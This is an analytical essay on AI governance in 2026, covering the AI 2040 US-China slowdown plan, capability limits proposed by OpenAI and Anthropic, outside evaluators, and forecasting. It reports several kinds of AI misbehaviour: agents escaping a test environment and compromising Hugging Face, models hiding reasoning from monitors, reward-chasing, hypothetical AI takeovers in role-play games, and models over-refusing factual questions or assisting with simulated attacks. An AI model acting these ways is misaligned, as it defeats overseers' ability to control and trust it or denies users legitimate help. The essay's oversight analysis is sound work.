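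The Consortium can't wait forever, partly because even slow hidden projects eventually advance and partly because treaties lapse. Alexander notes that the START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades but collapsed in stages in 2023 and 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

Training dangerous AI also takes less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they have done recently, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. A system that once needed 100,000 chips would need two. Inspectors could not find every project once a university's computers were enough. The limits on new algorithms should greatly slow this trend, but stopping it completely could require very intrusive controls on research.

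For these reasons, Alexander thinks the two countries have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal. The plan allows the pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved, but each extra year would make the agreement harder to enforce.

### What would each government be signing?

AI 2040 uses a dispute in 2031 to show how the two governments would settle their differences. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. This would be very valuable, but regulators rely on testing each model before release, and a model that kept learning could become dangerous afterwards. American regulators want to ban the method, but their Chinese counterparts don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the US.

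*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure at all. International agreements usually limit how countries can pressure each other, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Here, the US and China would each give the other the power to ruin its economy without first agreeing on how to resolve disputes. The essay doubts that they could easily agree on a method, because any tie-breaking rule that suited the US would probably be unacceptable to China.

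One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose, and would gladly adopt a better system if someone designed one. The author added that even a loose arrangement would be a big improvement on a race. That may be true, and it is a reason to want the deal, but the governments would still have their reasons for refusing to sign it.

Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when two governments that distrusted each other coordinated constantly without detailed rules. But that alliance formed only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the two governments didn't have to agree on whether Germany was dangerous.

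China may not think it needs a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, robots and much else, so its leaders might reasonably expect to catch up. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side, and probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. As long as both are true, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. He hopes that alarming incidents, or the continuing American advantage in compute, will change their minds. If China catches up, the US would have more reason to want an agreement.

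Chinese officials have endorsed the general idea. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in July 2025 for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". It also includes a statement that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But supporting a framework is much easier than accepting American inspectors and building data centres in Canada.

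The terms that would attract China might put off the US. China would get America's best algorithms, and its share of the world's compute would rise from 8% to 20%. Davidson worries that if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. Kokotajlo answers that the US would still have more compute, and that negotiators could change the terms until both sides were satisfied.

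### Privacy and trade secrets

The monitoring equipment that checks for secret training could also let governments read what people ask AI to do. By the 2030s in the scenario, those requests would include most business, engineering and political strategy. The plan reserves some compute for services that don't store customers' data, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds the allowance tiny. Worldwide, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run with guaranteed privacy and 100 million with a weaker form, while up to 100 billion would have neither, so the private share would be about 0.1%. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running a strong new model at home.

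In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that governments wouldn't need to monitor phones and laptops, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world, and nobody could organise that secretly. The largest successful training run across computers in different places has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. This is reassuring about personal devices, but not for someone whose work depends on an AI in a monitored data centre.

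The author who replied to the essay said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with far more private use. They also think every other plan except a shutdown would lead to worse surveillance, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. One commenter was not persuaded and asked why China would choose the version with privacy protections. The US and China would each have a strong interest in checking the other's training runs, but little in protecting the other's citizens from their own government.

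Companies would object to giving away methods that cost them billions of dollars to develop, and might demand compensation. Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese spies already obtain most of these secrets. If so, publishing them would give China less than it seems. But a method that Chinese intelligence has stolen can still be worth a lot to OpenAI if Anthropic doesn't have it. Publication would also reduce the incentive to fund new research. That would help slow capabilities, but governments might have to subsidise safety research to keep it going.

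### When the instruments work and people don't

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe. Even if every chip were in the right place and every log were accurate, someone would still have to decide what the evidence meant. He thinks this mistake is most likely in the first years, before regulators have much experience. Open research would at least let rival companies and outside scientists argue against a bad decision, though regulators could ignore them.

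His group has seen other human failures in role-playing exercises. In about ten of these, players started from an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. These games went better on average than those that began with a race, but some still ended in disaster. In roughly two games, governments cut compute without making research public. Alignment made little progress for several years, then a new American administration removed the limits and misaligned AIs took over. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The games show that a change of president could undo the deal even if nobody cheated, though ten games run by the plan's own supporters can't establish how often such failures would happen. Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% that Plan A would end in total catastrophe.

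### Starting at home

In *AI 2040*, serious American regulation comes after the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because of criticism from Richard Ngo. Starting with the deal, he says, means conceding too easily that a country can't regulate AI unless its rivals do. China would also be more likely to believe an American president who had already accepted some of the drawbacks of regulation. And negotiations in 2029 might come too late, since Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

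AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers four tentative ways to begin:

- Temporarily ban improvements to frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.
- Make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
- Let companies use AI in their research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
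- Set a limit on the risk each company may create, as judged by independent assessors.

The group would start with the simplest option and work down the list, choosing either the second or the third. The third has an unusual political advantage because it would slow a fast takeoff much more than a slow one, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would lose little by agreeing to it. The group considers a well-run risk limit the best of the four, but its example would allow each company a risk of AI takeover of roughly 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance of a takeover in about 17 months. The group admits that this is an enormous risk, and suggests the limit only because it thinks going at full speed would be worse.

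A country that slows down alone normally risks losing its lead. The group expects this to matter less for the US, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and would have less to copy or steal if those models improved more slowly. China would probably still gain some ground, since its developers could keep catching up until they ran out of American ideas to use. Kokotajlo accepts this, and would open talks with China at the same time. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo took a similar proposal to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and recommended cutting the share of compute that leading companies use for AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

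## How much coordination and monitoring exists today?

By December 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for ways to slow frontier AI, but the leading companies had not agreed on a common limit. Most coordination and monitoring is voluntary. A company announces its own pause, or gives an outside evaluator access on terms the company sets. Most binding rules concern disclosure or particular uses of AI, and don't limit how fast AI improves.

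Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,200 people working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help develop a plan for one, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

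### A limit based on prediction

Pachocki made a concrete suggestion on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text set aside for testing. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

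loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The table converts Pachocki's figures into typical probabilities (geometric means), assuming he uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that came with it |
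|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

Small reductions in loss, a model's prediction error, have come with large changes in ability, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki sees this as a reason to track loss, because it stays informative after models have become too capable for the usual tests. The same unpredictability makes it hard to say where a safe limit would lie. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring and alignment will keep up.

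OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the AI.

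Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. But they don't say where the first limit should be or, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company could therefore endorse the whole proposal without slowing the training of its next model. Reuters had found similar gaps in Pachocki's version, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

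Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. His main objection is that loss covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code, solve problems and act as an agent, which can make it much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, includes the scores he gave for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

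| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without improving its perplexity, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they test their models on different text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

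Kaplan adds that loss would be easy to game once it became a target. A company could report its loss on unusually hard-to-predict text, which would make the model look weaker. It could also do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries about this shift because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers never intended. A limit on loss alone might therefore lead to AI that was just as capable but less safe.

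Training compute would be a poor substitute. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer, so a limit at that level would have missed them. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps to develop its successor. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but companies would have to agree on much more.

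OpenAI's first threshold may also get harder to pass as models improve. Kaplan acknowledges that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. He still thinks more capable monitors could catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment.

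### Slowing down alone

Both companies have already slowed some of their own work. Axios reported on 9 September that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost". It did so without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

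Anthropic has put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by then, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

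Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. If a company would otherwise finish a new model every 120 days and could do no useful work during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 12% and a 60-to-90-day wait by 50 to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested its own version of this rule, with a wait of perhaps nine months.

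Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

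Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that the company probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. But holding back a release does little to slow a takeoff if the company's own staff can use the model, and Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from late February. A delay in pretraining affects the company's own research more directly. Six weeks is still only about a third of a four-month capability lag, so this delay alone wouldn't let a follower that far behind catch up.

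*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the third version of Anthropic's safety policy as a plan of action, because the company can change it at any time. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks everyone should have to do. According to a list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it also drops an earlier promise to slow or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. A company may have good reason to accept a limit only if its rivals do too, but if every company takes that position, none will slow down until someone organises an agreement.

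Amodei proposes legislation because he thinks only a law can ensure that everyone complies. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test models and could block their training or deployment. Altman and Brockman instead describe standards that developers would agree on among themselves, with no specific role for governments.

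Critics question how much regulation Anthropic will accept in practice. A leaked earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, said the draft also seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei calls his principles a minimum in his new essay and opposes broadly overriding state laws.

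### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated a public disclosure. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

The companies restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

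The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies did not promise to stop looking for weaknesses, and they appear to be continuing despite the reported request. They argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

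The episode shows that two bitter rivals can agree on a sensitive disclosure. But this was an easy case, because both depend on a secure internet and neither had to give up any of its lead. Their argument for continuing is also one that developers could use against any slowdown, since a rival might always make the same advance.

Secrecy was probably safer here, because published methods might have helped attackers. But the plan in *AI 2040* relies on open research logs, and some of them would contain discoveries like this one.

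The two companies also tested several of each other's models in 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. These were useful checks of finished models, but a slowdown agreement would also need checks on models still in training.

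### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model were misaligned only in certain situations, the report argues, the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways this argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes or becoming dangerous suddenly as they grow larger.

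Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), evaluators at METR, examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's July models was probably low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

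The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will therefore weaken as the models improve. If Anthropic's methods can't reliably detect misalignment in a weaker model, detecting it in a more capable model that conceals its goals would be even harder.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. They made minor changes after the company commented, but kept all their conclusions. For its November study of research acceleration, METR had much more access and different terms:

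| | October review of misalignment | November study of research acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | The internal risk report | Staff interviews and extensive internal data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Remove any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November METR also had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. Anthropic's reason for removing material, that the details could help other developers go faster, is a difficulty for public monitoring.

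Under these arrangements METR can decline to endorse a company's conclusions and publicly explain why, but it can't compel a company to hand over data or stop a training run. Government testers have been in a similar position. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to new models before and after release so that it could test them and offer feedback, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. But a test shortly before release may come months after a company has begun using the model in its own research.

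Closer monitoring may be coming. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. They would also track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides up its compute. OpenAI is also allowing some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Evaluators with this access could check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day rule, although they would still be there at the company's invitation.

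### What governments require

The main national agreement in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable (Mint, *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*).

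The signatories agreed to develop safety standards, and Altman has suggested that perplexity could help with this. The agreement provides a possible forum for discussing OpenAI's proposal, but none of the signatories has to adopt it.

Trump's statements have been inconsistent. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The November remarks are compatible with light domestic rules but hard to reconcile with the inspections and chip controls in *AI 2040*.

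American states have some binding rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't limit capability or the speed of research.

The European Union's AI Act is broader, but an amendment this July postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The delay has limited bearing on takeoff because those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but don't require them to advance at a common pace.

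On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, his proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 is a plausible place to negotiate because it includes both the US and China, but the compact is still a proposal and its published themes don't include a limit on capability.

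In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI, but China's government hasn't publicly accepted anything like the mutual inspections in *AI 2040*. No Chinese company signed the White House Accord, and the proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic are directed mainly at American developers and lawmakers.

### How far this is from the scenarios

*AI 2040* requires more than the companies or governments have so far offered:

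| Requirement | In *AI 2040* | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common limits | The US and China raise a shared ceiling together | OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves, but there is no agreed limit |
| Inspection | Each country checks the other's chips and data centres | Companies invite evaluators and control much of what they publish |
| Enforcement | Each country can destroy the other's new data centres | Companies can drop their own pauses, and the Accord has no legal force |
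| Chinese participation | China signs in 2029 | China supports global rules in principle |

Agreement on a common limit seems closest to being reached, at least among American companies. If all six signatories of the Accord adopted one, they could stop worrying that restraint would make them fall behind one another. But Chinese developers would reach that limit some months later and could then pass it. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier.

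In *AI 2040*, the US and China don't reach a deal until 2029, so the absence of one in 2026 doesn't contradict the scenario. But the scenario does assume that they will have people who can run the deal. Kokotajlo worries most that inexperienced regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake. Embedded evaluators could start gaining experience now, for instance by learning to tell research that makes AI safer from research that mainly makes it more capable. Anthropic currently makes that distinction for itself.

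## Can scenarios predict what governments and companies will do?

Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely to come true, but people often find the detailed version easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is the same event plus an invasion. The group that read about the invasion gave an average estimate of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the other group. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

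Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 as an example of the conjunction fallacy. Readers could easily make the same mistake about a US-China deal on AI. The deal sounds far-fetched on its own, but much less so at the end of a story in which an AI escapes, voters panic and a new president needs a way out, even though the story requires all of those events to happen as well.

A deal between governments can be fairly likely even if any particular story of how they reach it is unlikely, because they could reach it by many routes. If there were 20 mutually exclusive routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of a deal would be 20%. Estimating that chance would mean adding up all the routes, including those nobody has written down. A reader who commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out a route missing from the scenario, arguing that a government worried enough to make a deal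 with China would probably take over its own AI companies. The reader noted that the US had once banned alcohol outright.

### What political forecasters get right

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in 2005. As a group, the experts did little better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Those who relied on one big theory did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field.

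Tetlock also tested whether working through scenarios improved experts' judgement, and found that it tended to make their judgement worse. The more ways they imagined an outcome could happen, the more likely they thought it was, until the chances they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, made this mistake most. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar risk in its own method.

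Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. Some people consistently did well on political questions that had clear answers and mostly resolved within about a year. But he found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. A US-China deal in 2029 is within that limit, but its survival until 2040 is far beyond it.

In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at the oil company Shell dealt with this uncertainty by giving managers several possible futures, including one in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped. When that happened in 1973, the managers had already thought about how to respond. GO-Science similarly uses its five AI scenarios to test policies. None of the scenarios has to be right, because it expects the real future to include elements of all five.

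*AI 2040* has more in common with backcasting, in which people imagine a future they want and work out how the world could get there. RAND (2025) tried backcasting in a workshop on AI and describes it as "explicitly normative", meaning it starts from what people hope for. People can use it to find useful near-term policies even if they disagree about the ideal future.

### *AI 2027*'s record so far

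*AI 2027* was meant as a forecast, so its record is a fairer test of how well a detailed scenario can predict. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared its measurable predictions with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated the pace of progress on each one, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65%. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

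| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China's lag behind the best American models in mid-2026 | About six months | About four months on Epoch AI's index, which may be too low |
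| China pools its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company's security in mid-2026 | Good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Probably not good enough to stop current AI agents |

The technical grades are less exact than they look. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when Lifland and Kokotajlo compared it with a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. By November, events were five months ahead of the scenario on one measure of research acceleration. Still, most of the technical predictions got the direction right and the speed roughly right, which is impressive for a story that many readers had found absurd.

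*AI 2027*'s largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. It predicted that attention would rise, but the survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase. They suspect they chose a bad measure, because AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier.

The prediction that China would pool its projects looks like a clearer miss, but in August it was too early to be sure. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and predicted the pooling about 14 months later. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would take almost 19 months, until about November 2026. Moonshot was still releasing its own models that month, so there is little sign that the prediction was merely late. However, this kind of scoring gives partial credit for a slow technical trend but none for a political event that hasn't happened.

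American politics also pleasantly surprised Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027*, the leading company wins over the US government, but the Trump administration and Anthropic have fought repeatedly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the administration was more willing to restrain companies than he had expected. A year or two earlier, he would have said that governance was going worse than he expected and alignment better. By July 2026 he almost said the opposite, partly because the break-in at Hugging Face was worse than anything an AI does in the scenario's version of 2026.

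These cases include too few political predictions to show that politics is harder to forecast than technology, and the forecasters chose what to predict and how to grade it. Better evidence is that a political decision can depend on one person. In *AI 2027*, the choice between human extinction and survival comes down to a 6–4 vote, and one member switching sides would have produced a tie. By contrast, a trend in AI capability combines the work of thousands of people, using data centres that companies started paying for years earlier, so one person's change of mind rarely matters much.

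Forecasts can also change political events. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. Unlike a benchmark score, an official's policy might change because the official has read a prediction about it.

### How likely do its authors think *AI 2040* is?

Several of the *AI 2040* team's probability estimates for political outcomes have reached the public second-hand, and they answer different questions. Friedman reports one set in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Another comes from an August interview with Kokotajlo on a Lawfare podcast. The host said that Kokotajlo had raised his odds of Plan A, the verified US-China slowdown, from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face incident, and that he had also cut his odds of Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute either figure.

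| Estimate | Whose it is | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | The authors, according to 80,000 Hours | Plan A or something like it happens |
| 3 to 15% | Individual authors, according to Friedman | Plan A happens |
| 18% | Kokotajlo, according to Lawfare's host | Plan A happens |
| 48% | The authors' analysis, according to Friedman | The deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years, if it begins |
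| 15% | Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe, if Plan A happens |
| 28% | Lifland | AI takeover, if Plan A happens |

The first two ranges may differ partly because "something like it" covers more futures than Plan A itself. The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because Lifland's figure for a takeover is almost twice Kokotajlo's figure for all catastrophes, even though a takeover is only one kind of catastrophe. The two evidently disagree about how safe the plan is.

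If Plan A has a 3 to 15% chance of happening and a 52% chance of surviving its first ten years in good shape, the chance of both is about 2 to 8%. Kokotajlo's own figures give a 15% chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe (18% × 85%).

Kokotajlo's 15% already includes catastrophes that follow a broken deal, so it would be a mistake to multiply by both 52% and 85%. Suppose governments tried Plan A 100 times and both figures were right. The deal would last in 52 cases and break down in 48, and 15 cases would end in catastrophe. Even if all 15 catastrophes followed a breakdown, 33 of the 48 breakdowns would not lead to catastrophe. Kokotajlo expects something like this. He told 80,000 Hours that a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than having no deal, and perhaps better off, since researchers would have learned more about AI in the meantime.

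Kokotajlo's estimates also explain why he recommends Plan A even though he considers it unlikely. He gives only a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan D. If we treat avoiding a takeover and avoiding catastrophe as the same thing, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 0.75 points. With Greenblatt's 55% for Plan D and Kokotajlo's 85% for Plan A, the gain would be only 0.3 points. The case for campaigning for Plan A therefore depends more on how dangerous a race would be than on how likely the deal is.

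None of this makes the 18% reliable. One incident moved Kokotajlo's odds of a race by ten points. He may have been right to change his mind, but a change that large suggests that the difference between 15% and 18% means very little. Whether or not a deal happens, that single outcome can't prove either figure wrong. Forecasters can show that their probabilities are good only by making many forecasts and checking that things they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time.

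Readers can check two of *AI 2040*'s political predictions before 2029: the transparency law in 2027 and the presidential election dominated by AI in 2028. If both turned out to be wrong, there would be good reason to doubt its authors' political judgement.

### What happened to nuclear agreements

*AI 2040* uses the START treaties between the United States and Russia as a precedent, in a passage quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. Those treaties ended after thirty years. The last of them, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. It expired on 5 February 2026. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, says this left the two countries without a working verification framework for the first time since 1972.

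China's build-up helped to undermine New START, although China was not part of the treaty. When the United States negotiated it, it assumed that a force large enough to deal with Russia could also deal with China. The Atlantic Council (2026) explains that this assumption no longer holds. According to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), the Trump administration thinks the build-up has made agreements with Russia alone "obsolete" and wants a new one that limits all three countries. A US-China deal on AI could lose support in the same way if developers in other countries caught up, which might take months instead of decades.

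Support for restraint had also weakened in the United States. In late 2023, more than two years before the treaty expired, a bipartisan commission recommended a broad range of options for expanding the American arsenal, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

Even on the day the treaty expired, the next step was hard to predict. A Carnegie Endowment newsletter (2026) carried an Axios report that the two governments were close to a deal to keep observing it, although the draft still needed approval. In May, CENJOWS said they had no bilateral framework. If people close to the talks couldn't be sure what would happen that week, nobody should be very confident about what two other presidents will sign in 2029.

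The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, failed because a new American president didn't want it, even though verification had worked. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors were still reporting that it was complying when President Trump withdrew in 2018. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025 and attacked again on 28 February 2026. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* predicts that Iran will keep the expertise to build a bomb, and probably key materials too.

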